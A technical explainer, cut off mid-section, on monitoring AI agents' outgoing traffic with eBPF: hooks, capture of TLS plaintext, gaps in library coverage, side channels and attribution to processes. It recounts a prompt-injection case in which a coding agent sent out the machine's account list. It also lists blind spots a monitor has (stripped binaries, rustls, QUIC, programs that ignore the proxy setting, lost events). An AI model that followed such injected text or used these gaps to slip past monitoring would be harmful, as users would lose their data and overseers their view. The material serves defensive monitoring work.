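# Monitoring AI agents' outgoing network traffic with eBPF: process attribution and the detection of data exfiltration

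## How an agent's data leaves a machine, and what eBPF can observe

eBPF is a mechanism in Linux for running small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a chosen event occurs. Security engineers use it to watch network traffic at its origin: an eBPF program can record each connection that leaves a machine, together with the process that opened it. Since 2025 researchers have applied the technique to AI agents. An agent in this sense is a language model in a loop whose output tools turn into actions, such as running a shell command or editing a file. The program that runs the loop, calls the model and dispatches its tool calls is the harness; Claude Code and Gemini CLI are two examples.

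Egress is network traffic that leaves a process, a container or a machine. Most of an agent's egress is ordinary, such as requests to the model's provider, package downloads and pushes to a code repository. Exfiltration means sending data to a recipient not authorized to have it, and an agent can do this even if the harness has no fault. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) present a monitoring system for agents that uses eBPF. They told a coding agent to clone and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, which was presented as a build step, and read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server.

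The harness or its framework usually records an agent's prompts, responses and tool calls in an application-level log. This log describes the model's requests, but the network traffic comes from programs that run afterwards, often several steps removed from the harness.

### One message, from the harness to the network card

In an invented example, a coding agent's harness runs as process 4100 in a container. The model issues a command to run a build script, so the harness starts a shell (process 4107), which starts a Python program (process 4112). The Python program reads a 412-byte credentials file and posts it over TLS to 203.0.113.20 on port 443. When the script ends, the harness adds the line "build script finished, exit 0" to its log. The line is accurate, since exit code 0 means that the script reported no error.

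Process 4112, like every ordinary program, runs in user space, outside the kernel. It cannot access the disk or the network card directly, so it uses system calls to have the kernel do this. `fork` or a similar call creates the new process, `execve` loads Python into it, `openat` opens the credentials file, and `read` copies the 412 bytes into the process's memory.

To send data over the network, a process needs a socket, the kernel's object for one end of the communication. The process creates one with the `socket` call, which returns a number that identifies it, and then passes the destination address and port to `connect`. At that point, the kernel can match the process to the address it asked to connect to.

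TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the encryption protocol beneath HTTPS. The client and server first agree on keys, the client checks the server's certificate, and both then encrypt whatever they send. Linux programs mostly leave this work to a user-space library, such as OpenSSL, the best known. Python passes the library a readable web request containing the 412 bytes. The library encrypts the request, and the ciphertext goes to the socket through another system call. The message is therefore normally unreadable by the time it reaches the kernel's network code.

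The kernel splits the ciphertext into packets and puts addresses and port numbers at the front of each. A message this small normally fits into one packet. The packet passes from the container's virtual network interface to the host's real one, and the kernel commonly replaces the container's private source address with the host's own along the way. The packet then waits in a queue until the network card transmits it.

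The container is a set of ordinary processes under two kernel mechanisms. Namespaces give those processes their own view of the system, with a separate process list, file tree and set of network interfaces. Control groups, or cgroups, group processes so that the kernel can limit and count their use of resources. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* describes cgroups as nested directories, usually under `/sys/fs/cgroup/`, with files in each that manage the process numbers of its members. A standard container shares the host's kernel, so programs in that kernel can cover every such container on the machine. The process numbers 4100, 4107 and 4112 are the host's. Inside the container, the same processes have different, usually smaller, numbers.

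### Four vantage points

An observer can record this message in the harness, at a proxy, from packets on a network interface, or in the kernel.

The application-level log records the reason for the activity: the user's request, the model's response and the command that the harness ran. It has no record of the connection, because no component that writes to the log took part in it. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an eBPF monitor that tracks processes and files, explains that this kind of trace contains the events that participating components expose, so it may omit the operations of generated scripts, native binaries and child processes without instrumentation. Process 4112 is close to a textbook example. A harness could log more, such as the full text of the script, but that text would not be a record of what the script did.

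A proxy is a program that receives connections and forwards them to their destinations. It can log where each connection goes, and if the operator has installed a suitable certificate on the clients, it can also decrypt TLS, read the contents and encrypt them again. A proxy can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. It normally identifies the sender by a network address, perhaps with a login. In the example, the address belongs to the whole container, so process 4112 shares it with the build tools and package manager.

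Packet capture copies packets from a network interface, whether or not the programs using it cooperate. It records addresses, ports, sizes and times, and often the server's host name, which many clients send unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection. But the TLS payload is encrypted, and packets don't carry a process ID. A capture on the host's outer interface may not distinguish one container from another, because the kernel has already rewritten the source address.

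A sensor is a set of eBPF programs and the user-space process that loads them and reads their events. It works inside the machine, at the points where process 4112 makes its requests, so it can store the process number, the cgroup and the destination in one record. With a hook on the TLS library, it can also copy the message before encryption. The kernel does not hold the purpose of a request, however. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system-level tool cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious payload, because both produce the same kinds of system call.

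| Vantage point | Contents | Sender | Destination | Reason for the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-level log | None | The tool call from process 4100 | None | Prompt, response and command |
| Proxy | Only with TLS decryption | Network address, perhaps a login | Yes, for traffic routed through it | None |
| Packet capture | Ciphertext, with its size and timing | Container's or host's address | 203.0.113.20, port 443 | None |
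| Kernel sensor | Plaintext with a hook on the TLS library; otherwise sizes and ciphertext | Process 4112, its ancestors and its cgroup | 203.0.113.20, port 443 | None, unless the sensor also captures the agent's model traffic |

The last cell describes the approach used by AgentSight, which reads the agent's encrypted exchange with the model through the same kind of hook and matches it with kernel events. Zheng and colleagues say this is more efficient and manageable than packet capture or a proxy, but they give no measurements to support that. Their timings only compare runs with and without AgentSight. The four sources also work well together. For example, a proxy that blocks unknown destinations is still useful on a machine where a sensor identifies the process sending the traffic.

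### How eBPF works

The name eBPF comes from the Berkeley Packet Filter, which selects network packets inside the kernel. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. What Is eBPF, and Why Is It Important?* dates the extended version to Linux 3.18 in 2014, which added a new instruction set, shared data structures called maps, and the verifier. Packet filtering is now a small part of eBPF's use, and *eBPF Documentation*, the introduction on the project's website, no longer treats the name as an acronym.

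An eBPF program resembles a single function that the kernel runs whenever execution reaches a hook, a chosen point in the kernel or in an application. A developer usually writes the program in C and compiles it to bytecode, a compact set of instructions for an abstract machine. A user-space program called the loader passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. The kernel's verifier then examines every possible path through the program and rejects it if it might read memory out of bounds, use an uninitialized variable or loop without a guaranteed exit. The kernel translates accepted bytecode into the processor's own instructions, and the loader attaches the program to its hook. Each time the program runs, the kernel gives it a small structure of context, such as the arguments of a system call or the header of a packet.

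For anything outside that context, the program must call the kernel's helper functions. These return the current time, the current process's ID and the ID of its cgroup, which is most of what a record about process 4112 needs. *eBPF Documentation* stresses that the verifier checks that a program is safe to run but does not check its purpose.

An eBPF program can keep data between runs only by storing it in a map, a data structure in kernel memory that both eBPF programs and user-space processes can read and write. A sensor might use a map to store the IDs of all processes descended from process 4100. When process 4112 calls `connect`, the eBPF program attached to that call looks up 4112 in the map and reports the event only if the ID is there. AgentSight filters events this way, tracking process creation inside the kernel so that events from unrelated programs never reach user space.

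Events travel to user space through a ring buffer, a first-in, first-out queue. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*, one reason for sharing a single buffer among all processors was to keep events in order, which the older design, with a buffer per processor, could not do. If a process starts on one processor and exits on another, a sensor that receives the exit first will build a wrong history. The buffer has a fixed size. When it is full, the eBPF program fails to reserve space and continues without waiting, so the event is lost unless the program has a fallback. A sensor should count these failures, because otherwise an analyst cannot tell whether a connection never happened or its record was lost.

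The verifier restricts the loops, memory use and complexity of eBPF programs. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis, 2026), a review of 54 studies, lists stateful analysis, deep packet inspection and machine learning as tasks that these restrictions make hard inside the kernel. Sensors therefore collect and filter data in the kernel, and the user-space process reassembles messages and evaluates them.

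The review reports a median overhead of 2.4% of average CPU use, with 10 to 20% for programs on the kernel's busiest paths. The studies it covers range from attack mitigation to container security, so the median is only a rough guide to the overhead of monitoring an agent. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, using one server and three runs per condition, and found slowdowns of 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%. Cui and colleagues report an overhead of 0.2 to 3.5% for their process and file monitor. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which probably reduces the slowdown.

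Loading eBPF programs normally requires administrator rights. *eBPF on Linux*, a page in eBPF Docs, explains that since Linux 5.8 these rights have been split into separate privileges for loading programs and creating maps, for tracing, and for network programs. The same page notes that the kernel frees eBPF programs and maps once nothing refers to them. A crash of the loader can therefore end the monitoring, unless the loader has "pinned" these objects to a special file system, which prevents the kernel from freeing them. The monitoring also depends on a sound kernel. Cui and colleagues state that they trust the kernel, the verifier and the component that loads the monitor, and treat the agent's framework as untrusted.

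### The hooks along the message's path

Different hooks expose different parts of the event. A tracepoint, a marker that kernel developers placed in the source code at a defined event, is the natural choice for observing the start of process 4112. AgentSight uses the tracepoint `sched_process_exec`, which fires when a process loads a new program, to build the process lineage, the tree of processes that descend from the agent.

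A kprobe attaches to a kernel function that has no such marker. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_KPROBE*, the program receives a copy of the processor's registers and can read the function's arguments from them. Kernel functions can change between versions, so a kprobe may need more upkeep than a tracepoint. A variant, the kretprobe, runs when the function returns and can read its result. For example, a probe at the entry to `connect` records that process 4112 tried to reach 203.0.113.20, but only the return value shows how the call ended. For this reason, Agent-Warden waits for return values and ignores any file read that transferred no bytes.

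The user-space counterpart is the uprobe, a hook on a function in a program or library. A uprobe on `SSL_write`, the OpenSSL function that encrypts outgoing data, lets the sensor read the web request, including the 412 bytes, before it is encrypted.

Cgroup hooks limit an eBPF program to the processes in one cgroup, and so to one container. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR* covers hooks that run when a process in the group calls `connect`, or when it calls `sendmsg` to send a datagram over UDP, which needs no prior connection. The program can read the destination address, port and protocol, and get the process ID, user and cgroup from helper functions. It can also block the call or rewrite the address. The page's example silently redirects connections for one address to a service on the local machine. With such redirection, the address a process requested differs from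 the one its traffic goes to, and a sensor that records only one of them can mislead an investigator.

Another cgroup hook runs for each packet that enters or leaves the group's processes. Programs there can count, pass or drop packets but cannot alter them, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SKB*. This hook is a good place to measure how many bytes a container sends. Traffic control, the layer that queues and schedules packets, is further down, at the network interface. The Linux manual page *tc-bpf(8)* documents eBPF classifiers for both incoming and outgoing packets at this layer. A program there handles the packet close to its final form. However, the kernel may send the packet well after process 4112 made its call, so the process running at that moment may not be the sender.

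Security-module hooks run before sensitive operations, at the points where the kernel checks whether to allow them. SELinux and AppArmor use the same hooks for access control. When process 4112 requests a socket, an eBPF program at the `socket_create` hook can allow the request or return an error, which prevents the socket from being created. A kprobe program's return value has no such effect. A sensor can use security-module hooks only for recording, but they are the obvious place to enforce a rule once someone has decided on one.

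With hooks at these points, a sensor could report that process 4112, a grandchild of process 4100, opened a credentials file, connected to 203.0.113.20 and sent one short encrypted message. The log line about the build script would be consistent with that report. Whoever is responsible for the container would then have to determine what data was sent; which process, container and instruction to the agent it came from; and whether anyone had allowed that data to go to that address.

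## Reading messages before they are encrypted

The server a message is sent to may not identify who receives the data. Sharma (2024) demonstrates this in *Harden-Runner Now Supports Monitoring Outbound HTTPS Requests From GitHub Actions Runners*, using a security tool for GitHub's automated build machines. A build sends two requests to api.github.com, and each creates an issue (a ticket on GitHub). One issue goes to the organization that owns the build and the other to a different organization. In a real attack, the second issue could contain a stolen credential. Both requests use the same server name and port, so an observer needs the path inside the encrypted request to tell them apart. Harden-Runner uses eBPF to read that path before encryption.

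In plaintext capture, a sensor copies a message just before a program encrypts it or just after the program decrypts it. The sensor usually does this with a uprobe on the functions of a TLS library.

### The probes on writing and reading

To attach a uprobe, the loader gives the kernel a file and the position of a function inside it. The kernel places a breakpoint on the function's first instruction, so the monitored program needs no changes. Whenever a process that has loaded the file reaches that instruction, the kernel runs the eBPF program and then lets the process continue.

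OpenSSL's `SSL_write` takes three arguments: a TLS object, which holds the keys and state of one TLS connection; the address of the buffer containing the message; and the message's length in bytes. Programs on 64-bit x86 Linux pass these in the processor registers `rdi`, `rsi` and `rdx`. The eBPF program reads the address from `rsi` and the length from `rdx`, then calls a helper function to copy the bytes from the process's memory. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses this kind of eBPF program in a system that holds each of a container's outgoing connections until a separate program approves it. Each event from the eBPF program contains up to 16 KiB of plaintext, the message's full length, the calling thread and the TLS object.

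OpenSSL also has a newer function, `SSL_write_ex`, which takes the buffer and length in the same registers as `SSL_write`. Gopalakrishna's Python test program sent its requests through `SSL_write_ex`, and process 4112 in the earlier example probably would too, so a sensor needs probes on both functions.

`SSL_read` takes the same arguments as `SSL_write`, but when the call begins, the buffer does not yet contain the message, and the third argument is only the buffer's capacity. The sensor therefore uses two probes. The first runs at the start of the call and stores the buffer's address in a map under the thread's ID, since several threads may be reading at once. The second runs when the function returns. It looks up the address, gets the number of bytes received from the return value, and copies that many from the buffer. `SSL_read_ex` instead writes the count to an address supplied by the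 caller, so the first probe has to save that address as well.

*Heimdall* (2026), a paper on translating older eBPF programs into Rust, includes a listing of a tool that uses the same pair of probes to time host-name lookups. The code mistakenly copies 80 bytes however short the name is, so the event includes whatever came after the name in memory. A TLS probe would have the same bug if it copied the buffer's full capacity instead of only the bytes received, and the extra data could include fragments of older messages.

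### Linking the plaintext to a socket

The arguments of `SSL_write` identify the connection only by its TLS object and contain no network address. Gopalakrishna therefore adds a probe on `SSL_set_fd`, which a program calls to assign a socket's number to a TLS object. The sensor's user-space process looks up that number in `/proc`, the file system that exposes information about running processes, to find the socket's local port. In process 4112, for example, the TLS object might be assigned socket 3, whose local port, 50514, identifies the connection with 203.0.113.20.

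Some programs, including Node.js and Python's `asyncio`, never call `SSL_set_fd`. They have the library encrypt into a memory buffer and then write the result to the socket themselves. For these programs, Connection Escrow links the plaintext to the socket write that immediately follows the TLS call on the same thread. This depends on the order of events, so it is less certain than an explicit assignment. Gopalakrishna tested the link between plaintext and socket by interleaving messages from two TLS connections in one process, and every message stayed with the right connection. The lookup in `/proc` can lag behind the kernel by a few microseconds, during which the system uses the TLS object of the connection's first message instead.

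The sensor also has to capture every write on a connection, because web clients commonly reuse connections. Gopalakrishna's test programs sent a harmless request and then, on the same connection, a second request containing a secret that resembled a card number. A version that inspected only the first encrypted record let the second request through in all three programs, while the version that inspected each write stopped it. These tests used TLS 1.2 on a single machine and a simple placeholder classifier, so they are better evidence of how well the capture works than of how well the system classifies requests.

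### Rebuilding HTTP in user space

The copied bytes are unencrypted, but they often do not form a complete message. When the harness calls the model, the response usually arrives as a stream. A common format is Server-Sent Events (SSE), in which the server sends many small text events, each with a few more characters of the response. HTTP/1.1 may divide the stream into chunks, each preceded by its length, and the server may compress the whole body. One call to `SSL_read` can return part of an event or several events.

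The sensor's user-space process reverses these steps to recover the command that the model issued. It puts the fragments of each TLS object in order, removes the chunk lengths, decompresses the body, splits it into events and joins their text. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for Brotli, gzip and deflate compression, and for both streamed and single-piece responses. AgentSight has a similar mechanism for SSE. If the body is compressed, a single lost fragment can make the rest of it unreadable, because the decompressor needs the earlier bytes.

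HTTP/2 traffic is also harder to read because it splits messages into frames, can carry several requests at once on one connection, and compresses headers with a method called HPACK. Gopalakrishna notes that the frames containing the body are readable in the capture, while the headers need an HPACK decoder for each connection. The decoder builds a table of earlier headers. A sensor that attaches after the connection has opened lacks part of this table, so it may be unable to recover some later headers, including the request path.

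### Limits on what the kernel can copy

An eBPF program's stack is only 512 bytes, so the 412-byte credentials file would leave little room for the request around it. Bao and colleagues report that AgentLoupe therefore uses a scratch map, with separate space for each processor, and captures at most about 128 KiB per record. A TLS record holds only 16 KiB of plaintext, but a program can pass a much longer message to `SSL_write` in one call, and the library then divides it into TLS records.

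AgentLoupe also classifies messages as prompts or responses inside the kernel. It searches for keywords typical of OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats. The search uses `bpf_loop`, a helper available since Linux 5.17 that satisfies the verifier by limiting the number of iterations. The keywords appear near the start of a message, so classification works even when the capture is incomplete.

The plaintext then goes to user space through a 64 MiB ring buffer, which can hold about 512 records of maximum size if the user-space process falls behind. AgentLoupe marks truncated records and counts lost bytes, so an analyst can distinguish a short message from an incomplete one.

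For an agent, these limits matter most in long sessions. A harness commonly sends the whole conversation to the model with every request, and 128 KiB holds only about 30,000 tokens (the words or parts of words that language models process) of English text. If the harness passes a longer request to the library in one call, the capture cuts off the end, which usually contains the newest messages. Outgoing files can be cut off too. Connection Escrow captures only the first 16 KiB of each write, so when Gopalakrishna tested a 40 KiB message, the classifier could not examine the last 24 KiB.

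Capturing the messages seems to slow the agent only slightly. Bao and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, five times each, with the label-tracking part of AgentLoupe switched off. Two tasks took 1.7% and 3.1% longer, and the third took 0.1% less time. AgentSight added 1.7 to 4.5% on the same machine. The negative overhead shows that random variation between runs is about as large as the effect, so we can't estimate the overhead more precisely than "a few percent" from these figures.

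### Finding the encryption function

A uprobe needs a file and a position within it, which makes coverage uneven. The simplest case is a program that loads OpenSSL from a shared library, normally `libssl.so`. The library lists its public functions by name, so the loader can easily find `SSL_write`, and one probe covers every process that uses the file. But a container usually has its own copy in its image, and the sensor must find that file too.

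Many agent harnesses don't use the shared `libssl.so` file, so a probe on it records nothing from them. In AgentSight's documentation, Zheng and colleagues explain that Claude Code's executable includes BoringSSL, Google's variant of OpenSSL, and that Node.js has OpenSSL built in. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, so it uses that built-in copy. AgentSight's `record` command instead searches the executable for the function to probe. The function's position varies between builds, so a sensor has to repeat the search after each harness update.

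A single agent can therefore use several TLS libraries, so a probe that covers the harness may miss data sent by the programs it starts. A probe inside Claude Code's executable captures its requests to the model. If the model then starts a Python script, as in the example of process 4112, the script sends its data through Python's OpenSSL, which is usually a separate file. Git may use yet another library. Debian's Git packages have long used GnuTLS for HTTPS, and GnuTLS's functions have different names from OpenSSL's.

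Go programs almost always contain Go's own TLS code, `crypto/tls`, and Go passes arguments in different registers from C. Gopalakrishna therefore uses a second eBPF program for Go, which reads the buffer's address from `rbx` and its length from `rcx`. Connection Escrow's loader searches each executable for Go's TLS write function, then for a built-in `SSL_write`, and uses the shared library if it finds neither. It captured outgoing messages in all three cases. Reading responses from Go is harder, because a return probe changes an address on the program's stack, and Go moves its stacks while a program runs.

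Gopalakrishna reports that the write function in rustls, a TLS library written in Rust, has a different form and needs its own probe, which Connection Escrow lacks. Executables without function names are another gap. Developers often strip these names to save space, and someone then has to supply the function's position another way. For example, Zheng and colleagues say that AgentSight cannot trace the code editor Cursor with eBPF, partly because Cursor's TLS code is in a stripped file and partly because its messages use a binary format instead of JSON. AgentSight instead gets an application-level log by reading Cursor's own session files.

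Linux can also perform TLS encryption inside the kernel. The two sides first agree on keys in user space. The program then hands the keys to the kernel and writes plaintext to the socket, so the message is readable at a kernel hook. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026) describes Beeline, a proxy for traffic between services that uses a hook called `SK_MSG` to process data before the kernel encrypts it. Beeline sets up kernel TLS for the connections it manages, but other programs have to enable it themselves, so an agent monitor cannot rely on it being enabled.

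QUIC, the transport protocol beneath HTTP/3, runs over UDP. A user-space library normally encrypts each QUIC packet itself, so the message never passes through `SSL_write`, except in OpenSSL's own QUIC client. Bao and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues describe TLS probes only on functions like `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. Connection Escrow instead blocks all UDP traffic except name lookups through the cluster's own resolver. Many clients then switch to TCP, where Connection Escrow's TLS probes may be able to read the message.

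| TLS code | Typical programs | Where a sensor reads plaintext | Support in the systems above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared OpenSSL | Python | Functions in `libssl.so` | AgentSight, AgentLoupe, Connection Escrow |
| OpenSSL or BoringSSL inside the executable | Claude Code, Node.js, Gemini CLI | The same functions, at a position in the executable | AgentSight; AgentLoupe for Claude Code; Connection Escrow for a test program |
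| Go `crypto/tls` | Most Go programs | `crypto/tls.(*Conn).Write` | Connection Escrow, outgoing messages only |
| rustls | Rust programs | A function specific to rustls | Absent from Connection Escrow |
| Stripped executable | Cursor | A position found by other means | No eBPF capture of Cursor in AgentSight |
| Kernel TLS | Programs that enable it | The `SK_MSG` hook | Beeline, for the connections it manages |
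| QUIC | Browsers and other HTTP/3 clients | Usually a function in the QUIC library | Connection Escrow blocks it |

These gaps exist because a TLS uprobe observes a function in a particular file, and a process may never call that function. By contrast, a hook on `connect` observes the socket, a kernel object that any program needs for an ordinary TCP connection, whatever its language or library. If the uprobe records no plaintext, the process may have sent nothing, or it may have sent data through code that the uprobe doesn't cover.

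A sensor that hooks both the kernel and the TLS library can estimate how much encrypted traffic it fails to read. If the kernel records that a process sent 40 KB to port 443 but the TLS probes recorded no message for that socket, the operator knows that the library coverage is incomplete and which executable to examine. Connection Escrow does not forward an encrypted message unless it receives the corresponding plaintext.

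The same difference affects how far each record can be trusted. Gopalakrishna assumes an agent that misbehaves because of hostile instructions in its input but still uses its normal libraries, and he considers plaintext capture suitable for this case. For a process running hostile code, he relies on the connection hook, because the process controls the memory that contains the TLS code.

### Comparison with a proxy that terminates TLS

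A proxy can also read plaintext if the clients trust its certificate. It terminates TLS, meaning the client's encrypted session ends at the proxy and a second encrypted session connects the proxy to the real server.

The proxy has several advantages over uprobes. It does not depend on the client's TLS library, so it can read traffic from OpenSSL, Go and rustls. It receives the complete message without a 16 or 128 KiB limit, and a full buffer delays the traffic instead of losing part of the record. It can also run on a different machine, out of reach of a compromised host.

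The proxy's certificate may have to be added to every container image and language runtime, since each may keep its own list of trusted certificates. Some programs will still reject it because they accept only a specific certificate from their server. Sharma cites the difficulty of monitoring Docker images as a reason for choosing eBPF. The proxy also holds keys that let it read and alter everything it handles. With uprobes, the client's session extends to the real server. In all six of Gopalakrishna's main test runs, the programs verified the server's real certificate while the sensor read their messages.

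A proxy also has to receive the traffic. In a test on a small Kubernetes cluster, Gopalakrishna used the `HTTP_PROXY` environment variable to direct an agent to a proxy that was set to refuse everything. The proxy blocked a request from an ordinary web client, but a program that opened a connection directly still reached its destination, because programs can ignore the variable. Connection Escrow stopped both. A firewall that lets traffic leave only through the proxy would prevent such direct connections, but Gopalakrishna did not test this.

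An operator with sensitive data may want both methods, because the kernel sensor can report connections that bypass the proxy, and the proxy can read messages from libraries that the sensor does not cover.

### What remains without plaintext: addresses and names

Sometimes the sensor cannot read a message, or it reads one that the program has already encrypted. If a backup tool encrypts files before uploading them over HTTPS, a probe on `SSL_write` captures readable HTTP headers but an unreadable body. Git over SSH, a common way for coding agents to push code, does not use TLS, so the TLS probes record nothing.

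The kernel still has the destination address and port, because it needs them to route the traffic, but the address may not identify the service. Many websites and AI providers use content delivery networks, whose servers share addresses among unrelated customers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports this problem in a detector for unapproved agents on Windows. The detector could identify a provider behind a shared network only while the provider's name remained in Windows' cache of recent lookups, which was one to five minutes. That detector examines the machine at intervals, whereas an eBPF sensor runs when each lookup or connection happens, so it can store the two together before the name disappears.

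A monitor can capture a host name at two moments. The first is the DNS lookup, which translates the name into an address. Traditional DNS queries are unencrypted, so a packet capture shows the name. *A Survey on DNS Encryption* (Lyu, Habibi Gharakheili and Sivaraman, 2022) describes three encrypted replacements. DNS over TLS, a standard since 2016, uses its own port, 853, so an observer can still recognize it. DNS over HTTPS, from 2018, uses port 443 and looks much like other web traffic. DNS over QUIC was still a draft at the time of the survey and has since become a standard.

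Encrypted DNS mainly hides domain names from observers on the network. Many programs on the machine still pass the domain name unencrypted to a function in the system's C library, where a uprobe can copy it, as the lookup timer in *Heimdall* does. Go programs often use their own resolver instead of this function. A program that performs DNS over HTTPS itself sends the query through its TLS library, so the sensor can read the name only if it also probes that library.

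The DNS lookup is also network traffic. Gopalakrishna points out that Connection Escrow holds the connection but not the lookup before it. The query eventually reaches the DNS server responsible for the name, even if the system then refuses the connection. A complete record of outgoing traffic therefore includes lookups that are not followed by a connection.

At the start of a TLS connection, the client's first message, the ClientHello, usually includes the server's name unencrypted so that a machine hosting many sites can choose the right certificate. Connection Escrow reads this name and applies its rules to it. If the name is missing and the first bytes contain no recognizable request, it can use only the address and port.

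Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is a TLS extension that hides the server name. The client sends an outer message with a general name, typically one belonging to the hosting provider, and encrypts the real name with a key that the server's operator publishes through DNS. An observer sees only the general name, so a rule based on it would treat all sites behind that provider alike. ECH does not change the request that reaches `SSL_write`, which still contains the real host name, so it has little effect on a sensor that can capture this plaintext. If the sensor can't capture it, ECH and encrypted DNS together can leave only an IP address shared by several sites to identify the destination.

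### What sizes and timing reveal

TLS hides the content of a message but preserves much of its size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where C is a small constant. For process 4112, a sensor without plaintext could still report that a short encrypted message left soon after the process read a 412-byte file. This fits the theft of the file, and it equally fits an ordinary request of similar length.

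Researchers have extracted much more from longer exchanges, particularly the streamed responses of language models. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) studied services that sent each token as soon as the model generated it. The size of each encrypted message reveals the token's length in characters. Some services repeated the whole response so far in every message, so the increase in size from one message to the next gives the length of the newest token. If three successive messages measured 205, 210 and 218 bytes, the two newest tokens had 5 and 8 characters.

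A huge number of sentences can share the same sequence of token lengths, so the researchers trained a language model to translate lengths into likely text. They gave it the preceding sentences as context and used sample responses to teach it the assistant's style. They accurately reconstructed 27% of the responses and inferred the topic of 53%. The attack assumed English text and no padding, and they demonstrated it on ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot. Providers responded by adding random amounts of padding. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* reports that the company worked with the researchers and patched its own services.

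*Whisper Leak* has the narrower aim of recognizing a single topic. McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted responses and trained classifiers on packet sizes and intervals, keeping 20 of the versions for testing. They scored each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if the classifier ranks every conversation on the target topic above all the unrelated ones. The best classifier reached at least 98% for 13 of the models, and the weakest result was 71.2%.

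They also estimated how the attack would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning the classifier would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They urge caution about this projection, which is warranted because even zero false alarms among all 11,716 unrelated questions would be statistically compatible with a rate of about one in 3,900. At that rate, the 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target would produce two or three false alarms, and most alarms would be wrong.

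The defenses helped only partly. Random padding reduced the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending tokens in groups of five reduced another from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets had a similar effect and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots, with pauses for tools and bursts for files or images. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, which uses these patterns to identify agents and their behavior. It divides the traffic between a user and a hosted agent into time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and trains a neural network on these counts. It identified which of 50 known agents was in use with 86.7% accuracy and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.866. It distinguished five kinds of behavior, such as web search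 and image generation, with 94.1% accuracy. When the test included agents that were not in its training data, the median F1 score for identifying agents stayed above 0.80.

Zhang and colleagues designed their prompts to trigger each agent's characteristic functions, which probably makes the agents easier to tell apart than in ordinary use. The team then inferred users' occupations from the agents they used. For simulated users, the correct occupational group was among the top three of 12 in 73.9% of cases for occupations with high exposure to language models and 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%, based on their usage preferences. Choosing three groups at random would succeed in about 25% of cases if the groups were equally large.

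A larger benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified the model behind encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy, the category of the prompt with 76.7%, and the task of a group of cooperating agents with up to 90.7%.

Most of these studies take the attacker's perspective, but a defender could use the same signals to recognize agent activity without reading its content. *ANT* (2026) introduces a data set for this purpose, because existing ones lacked traffic from agents that alternate between model calls and tools. Detecting exfiltration is much harder. The classifiers above need labeled examples of each activity, and they recognize activities that produce many packets in a repeated pattern, whereas a single upload of 412 bytes provides only one size and one timestamp.

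### The capture store as a collection of secrets

Plaintext capture creates a second copy of the data it is meant to protect. Zheng and colleagues warn that AgentSight's records can include prompts, responses, file paths, headers and network destinations, and that users should treat the logs and databases as sensitive. A harness normally authenticates to the model's provider with an API key or token in a header, so each captured request may contain a working credential. If process 4112 sends the credentials file, the sensor also stores those 412 bytes.

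AgentSight's `record` command writes its database to the current directory by default, which for a coding agent is often the repository it is working on. Unless the operator moves or excludes the file, a later command could read it or commit it to version control.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe both pass captured traces to a second language model, which looks for signs of an attack. If an outside provider hosts that model, the monitoring sends prompts and possibly secrets off the machine. AgentSight can also export captured model calls to a separate logging server. An operator has to include the provider and the logging server in the list of permitted recipients, and should probably remove credentials from the data before sending it to either.

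A probe on a shared library runs for every process that uses the file, including other users' programs and services unrelated to the agent. Filtering by process inside the kernel prevents the monitor from storing their traffic, which is a better safeguard than deleting it later.

Some tools avoid much of the problem by storing less. Harden-Runner, in its 2024 version, displayed only the method and path of requests to two GitHub hosts, which was enough to reveal the issue in the wrong organization. Canale and Soulis's detector reads no content and shows users a notice when it finds an agent. An operator can also store a cryptographic hash of each message instead of its text, and later compare it with the hash of a known file. However, hashes offer little protection for short or predictable secrets, since anyone with the store can test guesses against them. Metadata is safer to store but can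 still reveal personal information, since AgentPrint could infer occupations from traffic patterns alone.

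## Attributing a connection to a process and a container

Plaintext capture can show what a message contained, but whoever runs the container also needs to know which program sent it. Attribution means linking a connection to the process, container and agent session responsible for it. Several processes can share that responsibility. The opener creates and connects the socket, the sender passes the bytes to it, and the initiator causes the sending, for example by starting the sender or requesting a service from it.

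In the example, the Python process 4112 is both the opener and the sender. The harness (process 4100) is the initiator, because it ran the command that led to the upload. The opener and the sender each make a system call, so a sensor can record them directly. No system call identifies the initiator, so an analyst has to infer it from the process lineage, requests between processes, or the agent's exchange with the model.

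### Identifiers at the system call

When process 4112 calls `connect`, the eBPF program attached to that call runs on the same thread during the call. The kernel's "current task", the thread the processor is running, is therefore the caller. The Linux man page *bpf-helpers(7)* documents the helper functions that read the current task's identifiers.

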